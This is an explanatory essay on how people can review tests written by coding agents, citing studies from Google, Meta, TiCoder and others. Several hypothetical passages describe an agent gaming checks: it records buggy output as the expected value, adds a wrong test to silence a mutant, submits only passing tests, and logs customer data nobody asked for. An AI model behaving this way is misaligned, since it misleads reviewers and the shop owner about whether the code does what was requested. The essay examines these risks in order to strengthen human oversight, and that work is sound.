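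### Coverage beside the code

When someone at Google sends a change for review, the tests run automatically and the review tool colours the line numbers. Green marks a line that ran and orange marks a line that no test reached. The tool also gives two coverage percentages for each file, one for the whole file and one for the lines added or modified in the change.

*Code Coverage at Google* (Ivanković, Petrović and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey sent to 3,000 people who had contributed code at Google, 512 of whom replied. When reviewing, 40% of respondents used coverage often or very often, and another 28% used it sometimes. One respondent found coverage more important when reviewing than when writing code, because without it "it is hard to see if edge cases are covered quickly".

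Line coverage is a poor guide to edge cases, though. The shop's fee calculation is a single line, so one test of a £60 order would mark it as covered. For some languages, Google also measures whether the tests take both branches of a condition, but the £60 and £40 tests do that without testing an order of exactly £50.

Arguelles, Ivanković and Bender (2020) recommend on Google's testing blog that reviewers concentrate on the code that tests leave uncovered, because knowing what is uncovered is more useful than knowing what is covered. No test checks a line marked orange, meaning uncovered, and the reviewer can then decide whether that line matters.

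To measure the display's effect, Google hid it for three months in 2019 on 29,149 randomly chosen changes and left it on for about 28,600 others. *Productive Coverage* (Ivanković, Petrović and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The figures below are medians for the 94% of changes where nobody tried to open the detailed coverage log.

| | Coverage shown | Coverage hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in coverage during the review | 0 points | 0 points |
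| Reviewer's active time | 584 seconds | 658 seconds |
| Author's active time | 1,374 seconds | 1,429 seconds |
| Time from request to acceptance | 1,062 minutes | 1,116 minutes |

The display did not measurably raise coverage, perhaps because median coverage was already above 90% at the start of a review and Google's developers had worked with the display for years. But it did save reviewers 74 seconds, or 11% of their time.

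The researchers suggest that showing coverage saves time because a reviewer who can't see it has to open the test files to find out whether a test exists for a line. If so, the display saves time partly by letting reviewers skip the test files, where the expected values are. That is acceptable when the only question is whether a test exists, but it is a concern for anyone worried about wrong tests. The experiment can't confirm the explanation, because it timed whole reviews and not individual files.

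Google later built a tool that comments on uncovered lines during review if they resemble well-tested code elsewhere in the company or run often in production. While introducing it, the researchers withheld some comments for comparison. Test coverage of the affected lines had improved by the end of the review in 8% of cases where the comment was withheld, 12% where it appeared but nobody responded, and more than 50% where somebody marked it as helpful or pressed its "Please fix" button. Much of that last increase probably comes from people pressing the button on gaps they already meant to fill.

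Filling a gap in the tests can uncover a bug. In one review, the reviewer pressed "Please fix" and suggested a test for what happens when a certain call fails. The author wrote it and replied that it had "caught a bug here". The test helped because the author expected a particular behaviour, saw that the code did something else and changed the code. An agent given the same message could instead run the code, record the result as the expected value and produce a passing test with the bug still in place.

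### How Google chooses mutants

Mutation testing can find weaknesses in lines that coverage marks green. Google has shown mutants to authors and reviewers during code review since 2014. Petrović and Ivanković (2018), in *State of Mutation Testing at Google*, explain that testing every possible mutant would cost far too much in a codebase of two billion lines, and that developers could do little with an overall mutation score. So the system works on one change at a time:

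1. It runs the coverage analysis and keeps only the changed lines that at least one test runs.
2. It drops code that developers rarely want to test, such as lines that write to a log.
3. It makes at most one mutant for each remaining line. The change might swap one comparison for another, replace "and" with "or", alter some arithmetic or delete a statement.
4. It runs the relevant tests on each mutant and discards every mutant that makes a test fail.
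5. It posts some of the survivors as comments on the change, up to seven times the number of files.

Each comment has a "Please fix" link, which a reviewer can use to ask the author for a better test, and a "Not useful" link. The author may ignore the comment unless a reviewer insists.

*Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version of the system. It gives priority to types of mutation that have survived tests and that developers have liked in similar code, rather than picking types at random as before.

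| | 2018 paper | 2021 paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes analysed | 72,425 | 776,740 |
| Mutants generated | 1,159,723 | 16,935,148 |
| Mutants shown in reviews | 150,854 | 2,110,489 |
| Shown mutants with feedback | 11,049 (7%) | 66,798 (3%) |

Developers at first judged 85% of the reported mutants to be unproductive. After the team wrote more than a hundred rules for skipping uninteresting code, they judged 89% to be productive. These ratings cover only the small minority of mutants that anyone clicked on, so they may not hold for the rest.

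One kind of unproductive mutant resembles the £50 test. Suppose the code creates a list with room for 64 items and the mutant changes the number to 16. A test could detect the change, but it would check the implementation rather than the specification, and it would fail when somebody changed the number for a good reason. Google's rules can skip this mutant because code that sets a list's capacity is easy to recognise. They could not identify `total > 50` as an implementation detail to leave untested, because a comparison like this usually expresses a requirement.

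Like Google, Facebook has a tool that shows mutants to reviewers in its own review system, according to *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (2020). Facebook's tool learns semi-automatically which kinds of mutation are interesting and where to apply them, while Google's team wrote its rules by hand.

### Do mutants lead to better tests?

In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) looked for lasting effects of mutation testing on 446,604 files. They defined a file's exposure at each change as the number of earlier changes to it that had come with reported mutants. For comparison, they sampled 8.8 million changes from projects that used coverage but not mutation testing. They measured testing effort by counting the separate blocks of edited lines in the test files.

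Developers respond to mutants. Within a single review, the median change gained one block of test edits after the mutants appeared, compared with none where developers saw only coverage. The median number of surviving mutants fell from one to zero by the time the author submitted the change.

Over the longer run, files with more exposure received more test edits (a rank correlation of 0.9), while in the coverage group, files with more exposure received slightly fewer (−0.24). The researchers calculated the 0.9 from averages at each level of exposure, so it shows that the rise was steady but gives little indication of its size. New mutants were also less likely to survive in files with more exposure (−0.50), which suggests that the extra tests caught more than the mutants that had prompted them.

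Projects in the study chose whether to use mutation testing, so teams that opted in may have cared more about tests to begin with. The researchers checked whether larger changes, their sampling method, or a drive to raise coverage could explain the pattern, and concluded that none of them did. Teams' greater interest in testing might still explain some of the gap between the groups, but it alone would not obviously make tests improve as exposure to mutation testing grows.

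They also asked whether mutants correspond to real bugs. They took 1,502 fixes of high-priority bugs and generated mutants on the affected lines before and after each fix. They called a bug "coupled" to a mutant if the mutant survived the tests that existed before the fix but failed the tests added with it. Of these bugs, 1,043 (70%) were coupled to at least one mutant. The existing tests already ran the affected code, so measuring coverage would not have revealed the problem.

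The researchers infer that the team would have had a good chance of preventing the bug if a reviewer had seen the mutant when the bug first entered the code. That inference depends on what the author would have written in response. The developers who wrote the tests that eventually caught those mutants knew about the bug, and therefore the right expected value. A developer who had not yet noticed the bug might still have discovered it while working out what to expect, as the author in the coverage exchange did.

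The remaining 459 bugs had no coupled mutant. The researchers read 50 of these and found 23 for which no obvious kind of mutation exists, including bugs in high-level specifications. They write that mutation testing can help developers check whether they have implemented an algorithm correctly, but "not whether the correct algorithm is implemented".

### Mutants of the delivery fee

The agent's line contains the comparison `total > 50`, and Google's system has five replacements for this kind of comparison. The table shows what happens when the shop's tests run against each one.

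| Replacement for `total > 50` | With the £60 and £40 tests | With the £50 test as well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `total < 50` | Both tests fail | Killed |
| `total <= 50` | Both tests fail | Killed |
| Always true, so delivery is always free | The £40 test fails | Killed |
| Always false, so delivery always costs £5 | The £60 test fails | Killed |
| `total >= 50`, which the owner wanted | **Survives** | Killed, because the £50 test demands £5 |

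If the tool posted the surviving mutant, the reviewer would learn that no test fails when `>` becomes `>=`. This directs attention to an order of exactly £50, and a reviewer who then checks the owner's sentence will find the bug. A mutant can therefore help expose wrong production code even though the tool cannot determine which version is right.

The £50 test kills all five mutants. Google's system shows only mutants that survive the tests, so the reviewer would see no comment on the line, whichever mutant the system chose.

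Suppose instead that the agent submits the two weak tests, the tool posts the surviving mutant, and the reviewer presses "Please fix" without thinking about which operator is right. The agent can satisfy the request by adding a wrong test, in which a £50 order pays £5. Petrović and his co-authors observe that code authors and reviewers at Google often object when killing a mutant would require a bad test. An agent told to eliminate surviving mutants has much less reason to object.

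The reviewer may not even see this clue, because the system makes only one mutant for each line. If it chose evenly among the five replacements, it would pick `>=` one time in five. The tests would kill any of the other four, and the reviewer would see nothing. Google defends the limit by showing that most mutants on a line have the same outcome, so one usually represents the rest. The delivery fee is an exception because only the important mutant survives.

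The correct £50 test would have failed on the agent's code. Google's system needs coverage to choose mutants and does not compute coverage for a change with a failing test, so the correct test would stop the analysis that the wrong test passes with a perfect score. The failing test would be a much better warning than any mutant, but an agent that keeps working until everything passes is unlikely to submit it.

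A tool could also show reviewers some of the mutants that the tests kill. A comment that the £50 test fails if the code uses `total >= 50` would show the reviewer the owner's rule, which they might recognise. Reviewers probably wouldn't want to see every killed mutant, because only 12.5% of mutants survive at Google, or about one for every seven killed. Showing only mutated comparisons in new code would shorten the list, but reviewers would still have to judge each one against the request. The Google studies measured responses only to surviving mutants.

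### Tests that are easier to read

Tests from tools such as EvoSuite are often hard to follow, with meaningless names and arbitrary inputs. *Large Language Models for Unit Testing* (2025), a survey, describes two attempts to improve them with a language model. UTGen, by Deljouyi and colleagues, uses a model during test generation to supply inputs that fit the context, write comments and suggest variable names. Biagiola and colleagues use a model to rename the variables and test methods in EvoSuite's tests without changing the tests' behaviour or coverage.

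For the shop, a generator might produce a test called `test3` that calls the function with 50 and asserts that the result is 5. A model could rename it `test_order_of_50_pays_for_delivery`. The new name describes the expected behaviour in English, so somebody who knows the owner's rule can quickly see that it is wrong. Realistic inputs also help, because a person can say what delivery should cost on an order of £50 but would have to think about an order of −£1,377.

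Better names and comments don't change what a test checks, though, so a test with the wrong expected value stays wrong. The model may also take its wording from the code, in which case the mistake appears in the test's name as the shop's policy. A reviewer who hasn't seen the request could find the clear version more convincing than the obscure one.

Researchers can measure the readability of tests by how many bugs people fix with them, or how quickly. But people fixing bugs this way treat a failing test as correct and look for the fault in the code, whereas a reviewer has to doubt the test as well. In experiments closer to the reviewer's task, explanatory comments did not significantly improve programmers' judgement of model-written assertions, even when the comments were exact. Readability probably matters more for tests that people can't otherwise decode, unlike the £50 test.

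### Reviewing the tests on their own

Sun and colleagues suggest that teams review test code in a separate pass, especially when a change contains a lot of production code, and consider requiring reviewers for test files. Nobody in their study tried this. Tests reviewed alone had higher comment rates, but that may be because those changes differed in other ways.

The argument for reviewing tests separately from the production code is stronger when one agent wrote both. A reviewer who has the tests and the owner's message, but hasn't opened the code, has to check the £5 against "£50 or more". Pastore and colleagues' online workers judged assertions in roughly this way and often rejected correct ones when the documentation was poor, so hiding the code probably helps only if the reviewer has a good statement of intent.

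If the change were split into two pull requests and the tests went first, the £60 test would fail on the old code and CI would block it. If the production code went first, the team would be accepting untested code. Reviewing one pull request in two passes avoids both problems, and the second pass can check whether the tests call the real code, which the first cannot.

### Naming the source of each value

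Sun and colleagues also propose adding questions about tests to pull request templates, the standard forms that authors and reviewers fill in. They suggest asking whether the tests would fail under realistic faults, to address weak tests, and whether the assertions capture the intended behaviour, to address wrong tests. They did not evaluate either question.

Reviewers can easily give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question about intended behaviour. Those who are as confident in their mistakes as the programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' survey would presumably tick "yes" in good faith. A more demanding version would ask the reviewer to quote the words in the request that determine each expected value. For the £50 test, the reviewer would have to write "free on orders of £50 or more" next to an expected fee of £5, which contradicts it.

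Such a question has three useful answers: a quotation that supports the value, a quotation that contradicts it, or nothing to quote, as with the order that drops below £50 after a voucher. If there is nothing to quote, the reviewer knows to ask the owner.

The agent could fill in the quotations and leave the reviewer to check them. This might work better than the comments in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, because those comments restated the assertion, while the owner's words come from outside the test. But the agent must quote the original request and not its own summary, which may repeat any mistake in the test.

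Requiring reviewers to justify each verdict might help, but the evidence is thin. The closest evidence is that the ten programmers who explained their reasoning aloud performed better, and they had a researcher listening. A reviewer filling in a form has no listener and, with 60 tests to judge, may paste the same sentence 60 times. It would be quicker to ask reviewers to quote each rule in the request once and list the tests that depend on it, which would also show which rules have no test.

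## Can people review the tests instead of the code?

A reviewer who quotes the owner's rule beside each expected value still has to read both the tests and the production code, and agents keep adding to both. Some researchers propose that people read only the tests, or a specification that does the same job. Meta generates tests that its engineers need to read only if one exposes something unexpected. Other researchers and many reviewers doubt that tests are enough, because tests leave things out and people misjudge them.

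### Reading what the program should do

Lahiri's *Intent Formalization* (2026) makes the fullest case for reading something other than the code. It starts from what Lahiri calls the intent gap, the difference between what a user means and what a program does. Suppose a user asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the program could return 1, 2, 3, 4, or it could drop the repeated number altogether and return 1, 3, 4. The model picks one reading, and a user who never reads the code won't learn which.

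Lahiri argues that many people already accept agents' code with little or no review, so a checkable statement of intent is the only safeguard that can keep up. He proposes that models translate the request into such statements and that people confirm them.

| Form | What a person reads | How a computer checks the code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test | One input and its result | Runs the code on that input |
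| Assertion, such as a postcondition | A rule for every result | Evaluates the rule whenever the code runs |
| Logical specification | A rule in formal logic | Proves that the code obeys it for every input |
| Domain-specific language | A complete description in a specialised notation | Generates the code from the description |

General rules can be much shorter than the code they govern. One system that Lahiri describes writes class invariants, which are rules that hold for a whole data structure. He says a well-chosen invariant can replace hundreds of rules about single functions. He also reports that model-written postconditions caught one in eight of the real bugs in a standard collection from large Java projects, including some that Daikon's invariants missed.

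Reviewing only the tests doesn't save as much reading with ordinary test suites. In agents' pull requests that include tests, test code makes up about 40% of the changed lines, so a reviewer who read only the tests would skip at most about 60%. The shop's agent wrote three tests for one line of code.

A shorter rule can also be harder to judge. Lahiri gives the example of a logical specification for the elements that two lists share. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but it accepted an empty list as the output for any inputs, the same gap as in the correct postcondition for `common`. An automatic check exposed the gap by altering the outputs in input-output pairs known to be right and testing whether the specification rejected them. The check depends on those original pairs being correct. If the shop's pairs wrongly included a £50 order with a £5 fee, the check would lower the score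 of a specification that stated the owner's rule. Lahiri accepts that only the user can finally decide whether a specification is correct, and lists checking specifications among the main open problems.

### A question about one example

TiCoder, a research tool that Lahiri helped to build, puts a single test to the user before showing any code. Its designers first described the idea in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), where they simulated the user's answers. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried it with people. The tool works as follows:

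1. A model writes many candidate programs for the request, and many tests.
2. The tool runs every test on every candidate.
3. It picks the test that splits the candidates most evenly and asks the user whether the test is right.
4. It discards the candidates that contradict the answer, then asks again or shows what is left.

A test splits the candidate programs into those that pass it and those that fail it, and its score is the size of the smaller group divided by the size of the larger. Suppose six of ten programs for the shop use `>` and four use `>=`. A test for a £5 delivery charge on a £50 order passes on six and fails on four, so it scores 4/6, or about 0.67. A test for free delivery at £60 passes on all ten and scores 0. TiCoder would therefore ask the owner whether a £50 order should incur the £5 charge, the owner would answer no, and TiCoder would discard the six wrong programs.

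The owner has an easier job here than a reviewer who must approve a finished suite. The owner has to decide about only one order, not every possible input, and does so before seeing code that might suggest an answer. The tool chose this example because the candidates give different results for it. In a suite of 60 passing tests, the £50 test looks like the other 59, and approving it takes no action.

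But if all ten candidates used `>`, the £50 test would also score 0 and nothing would prompt TiCoder to ask about it. The method finds ambiguity only where a model's programs differ. Lahiri adds that sampling enough programs becomes expensive for large pieces of code.

### Fifteen people and three small tasks

Fakhoury and colleagues recruited 15 participants, six from industry and nine from academia, though Lahiri's article calls them professional developers. Each person did three short Python tasks, using a different assistant for each, and the researchers varied the order and which assistant was paired with which task. For each task, GPT-3.5-turbo had written the tests and four faulty programs in advance, and the researchers added a correct program based on the benchmark's own solution. Participants had to say whether any of the programs they were shown was correct and, if so, which one.

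One assistant showed participants all five programs. The other two, both versions of TiCoder, first asked about the same two tests. One version asked whether each test should pass, and the other showed the test inputs and asked participants to supply the results. Both versions then removed the programs that contradicted the answers.

| | No questions | Yes or no | User supplies the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
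| Tasks judged correctly | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Mental load, out of 100 | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Average time | 328 s | 284 s | 254 s |

The gain in accuracy from yes-or-no questions was significant (p = 0.001), but the gain from supplying results was not. Participants rated their mental load on five scales, and both versions of TiCoder lowered it significantly. The differences in time could be due to chance.

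The result is encouraging but doesn't show that people can review tests instead of code, because participants still read the remaining programs and could run them. The researchers had also picked tests that would remove one or two wrong programs, so people who answered correctly chose among three or four candidates instead of five. Part of the improvement must come from the shorter list. The sample was small, and the model is now several generations old.

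The answers to individual tests are more directly relevant. In one task, both proposed tests had wrong expected results, and everybody who got the yes-or-no version rejected them. One test treated "Hello_world" as two lowercase words joined by an underscore, which is easy to refute. Another task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0. Everybody who saw a test that expected 0 approved it, but when the assistant hid the result, half the participants supplied 3.

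Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might not have caught the error if the tool had proposed 3. That seems likely, since half of the people who worked out an answer unaided made the same mistake. A wrong answer also does lasting damage, because the tool then removes every correct program. The researchers recommend letting users skip a question they can't answer.

To see how far the method could go, the researchers replaced the user with a program that always answered correctly. GPT-4-turbo's top-ranked program was right on 63% of HumanEval problems with no questions, 78% after one yes-or-no question and 81% after five. The researchers report an average gain of about 46 percentage points after five questions when the simulated user also corrects wrong results, but the average across the seven models in their table is about 33, and the stronger models gained least. Today's models would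 probably gain even less on problems this simple, because they would get more of them right at the start.

### Behaviour that no test mentions

Suppose the agent's fee function also writes the customer's name and address to a log file that anyone in the company can open. All three tests run that line, so coverage is complete. No assertion refers to the log, and a tool like Google's probably wouldn't mutate the line, because it skips logging code. A reviewer would have to read the function, not just the tests, to see this line, which nobody asked for.

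The best argument for continuing to read the code is that a test suite describes only the inputs and effects its author thought of. Programs also use memory, open files and grant access, and a test that checks only a returned value covers none of these. Lahiri acknowledges that tests check finitely many inputs, so a program can pass all of them and still be wrong. Proofs and specialised languages remove that limit. He describes a system that turned prose descriptions of 20 standard network formats into specifications and then into verified code. But the specification must still cover everything that matters, and most evidence for the approach comes from small benchmark problems.

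Human approval of tests is also unreliable, since programmers in the survey accepted about half of the incorrect assertions they saw. Kaufman and colleagues note that proposals to review tests or specifications instead of code assume developers can evaluate them, and call this assumption "largely unexamined".

Practising reviewers ask for more than tests too. According to the survey in Rahman and colleagues' *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, people will put effort into reviewing an agent's pull request if it has a limited scope, a rationale grounded in the project, evidence beyond passing CI, and a person who answers questions and will own the code afterwards. The researchers call the lack of these things "reviewability debt", which the reviewer has to make up for. Passing tests might supply some of the evidence, but they supply none of the other things.

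But reading the code might not have caught the shop's bug, because `total > 50` looks reasonable to anyone who has forgotten the words "or more". Reading both the code and the tests also takes longer than reading only one of them.

### Tests that nobody keeps

Meta (2026) argues instead that agents have made software development so fast that testing must catch bugs as changes arrive, without tests that people regularly update and maintain. Each of its "just-in-time" tests exists only for one proposed change.

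Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, distinguish these from ordinary "hardening" tests, which pass when a team adds them and guard against later mistakes. A "catching" test passes on the old version of the code and fails on the proposed change. It can't join the project's suite in that state, so the engineers either discard it or fix the change. The more successful of Meta's two systems works in steps:

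1. A model reads the change with its title and summary, infers the purpose, and lists ways in which somebody attempting it could go wrong.
2. For each risk, the system puts that mistake into the old version of the code.
3. A model writes tests that pass on the old version and fail on the version with the mistake.
4. The system runs these tests on the real change and keeps any that fail.
5. Fixed rules and several models estimate whether each failure is a bug or an intended change.
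6. During the trial, a person then decided whether to contact the author.

The author gets a message instead of a test to read. It describes a difference in behaviour, for example that an expression used to be true and is now false, and includes a question about whether that is expected. Becker and colleagues look forward to engineers getting such signals "without them ever having to look at test code itself". Authors who had intended the change could dismiss the message within a few minutes.

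The researchers generated 22,126 tests, some with older methods for comparison. About 1% passed on the old code and failed on the new. The share was 6.4% for the system that infers the purpose of a change and 0.2% for a tool that was trying to write hardening tests and produced such tests only by accident. Between mid-September and the end of October 2025, the team contacted 41 engineers, and eight confirmed a bug. Four of those bugs would have caused serious failures.

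One in five is a good success rate for messages that take so little effort to answer, but eight bugs are too few to predict how well the method will work elsewhere. Engineers also had to go through 600 failing tests by hand to learn which kinds were false alarms, though the rules and models have since cut that work by about 70%. Nobody knows how many bugs the system missed, and it runs only on changes that a separate model flags as high-risk.

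The shop's bug would get past it. The old code charged £5 on a £50 order and so does the agent's, so no test of that order can pass on one version and fail on the other. A correct test, which expects free delivery at £50, fails on both, so the system rejects it. The owner might instead get a message that a £60 order used to cost £5 to deliver and now costs nothing, which is what the owner wanted. Catching tests are good at finding accidental changes, but here the agent failed to change something that should have changed.

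Teams can also judge an agent's work by scenarios it never sees, as coding benchmarks already do. The TiCoder experiments used tests hidden from the tool to check whether each program was correct. If the owner had written "£50 order, free delivery" on a list kept from the agent, the agent's code would have failed, and the agent could not have edited the expected value to match. People would then not need to read the agent's own tests, but somebody would have to write or approve the list, and any case missing from it would go unchecked.

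### When the number of changes doubles

All of these proposals respond to a shortage of reviewers' time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured the shortage at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

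| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests per developer rose 2.09-fold. AI tools probably caused only part of the increase, and the researchers' main estimate of the gain within each developer's own work is about 1.5-fold. The total matters more to reviewers than the cause. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month and approved about twice as many changes without comment.

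He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. They call the merge rate essentially flat, though it drifted from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that undo an earlier one fell slightly. These results don't establish that the company had been reviewing too much. The researchers caution that the merge rate is a weak measure of quality once review has become more lenient, and that these measures miss defects, incidents and the difficulty of maintaining the code. Bug fixes also rose faster than pull requests in general, but the researchers can't tell whether they repaired old code or new.

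A test that passes but expects the wrong result is especially unlikely to affect the figures. Nobody undoes the shop's change, because CI passes and most customers pay the right fee. If somebody eventually notices the £50 orders, they will probably open a new pull request that changes one character and one expected value, and it will count as a bug fix.

At one company that put no limit on spending on AI tools, reviewers with twice the work kept approving changes but commented on a smaller share of them. The figures don't separate test files from other files.

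### How long would it take to read the tests?

Participants in the assertion survey took roughly 110 seconds per assertion. At that rate, 40 assertions take

40 × 110 s = 4,400 s ≈ 73 minutes.

The 73-minute estimate covers reading a short function and its description, but not finding the request or tracing any value back to it. It is more than seven times the ten minutes that GitHub's guide allows for an agent's whole pull request. An assertion about one delivery fee should take less time to review than a rule about every list, but an assertion that depends on several pages of setup could take longer. At the survey's error rates, a reviewer who spent 73 minutes would still approve about half of any wrong assertions.

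If each developer at the company reviews as many pull requests as they write, about 44 a month, and 43% contain tests, as in the records of agents' pull requests, they review about 19 pull requests with tests a month. Reading those tests takes about three hours a month at five assertions per pull request. At 40 assertions, which would be a lot for one pull request, it takes about 23 hours. Neither estimate includes time spent reviewing production code.

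Few teams can spare 23 hours per reviewer, so reading every assertion is realistic only where changes are small. Reading the code as well is sounder in principle but takes even longer. Meta's approach handles volume best because the number of messages depends on how many tests fail suspiciously, not on how many exist. Questions like TiCoder's also scale reasonably well, since a person answers two or three per task. But neither approach reliably brings the £50 order to a person's attention. Meta's catching tests can't, and TiCoder does so only if its candidate programs give different results for that order.

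### Which assertions deserve the time

A reviewer can spend the available minutes on the assertions where a wrong value would otherwise survive. These share some of the following features:

- The expected value follows from a rule that somebody chose, such as a price, a deadline or a permission, and general knowledge can't supply it.
- Two sensible readings of the request give different results for that input.
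- The agent changed the value to make a failing test pass.
- A mistake would cost money, expose data or be hard to reverse.

An assertion that an empty basket has a total of zero meets none of these conditions. If it is wrong, almost anyone who uses the program will notice. The assertion about a £50 order meets at least two. Perhaps three assertions in the shop's suite of 40 would depend on the owner's sentence, and reviewing them at 110 seconds each would take five and a half minutes. Even if tracing them to the request doubled that, the reviewer would finish in about the time GitHub's guide gives to reading the critical path and the CI settings.

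The person who made the request is well placed to make this selection without reading all 40, because they know which rules they care about and can mark them before the agent starts. For example, the owner could write "£50 exactly is free". Tools can add candidates by generating several programs and reporting the inputs on which they differ. A risk model like Meta's can pick out the changes that need closer reading, but it ranks whole changes, not individual assertions.

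The team has to decide how to handle the rest. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which pull requests may skip human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. Similarly, a team could require a named person to confirm every expected value that comes from a business rule, and accept the others if they pass automatic checks.

The agent that wrote the tests can help by listing the rules it relied on, but it shouldn't be the only one choosing which tests people review. An agent that read "£50 or more" as "over £50" didn't notice a choice there, so it would have no reason to list the £50 test.
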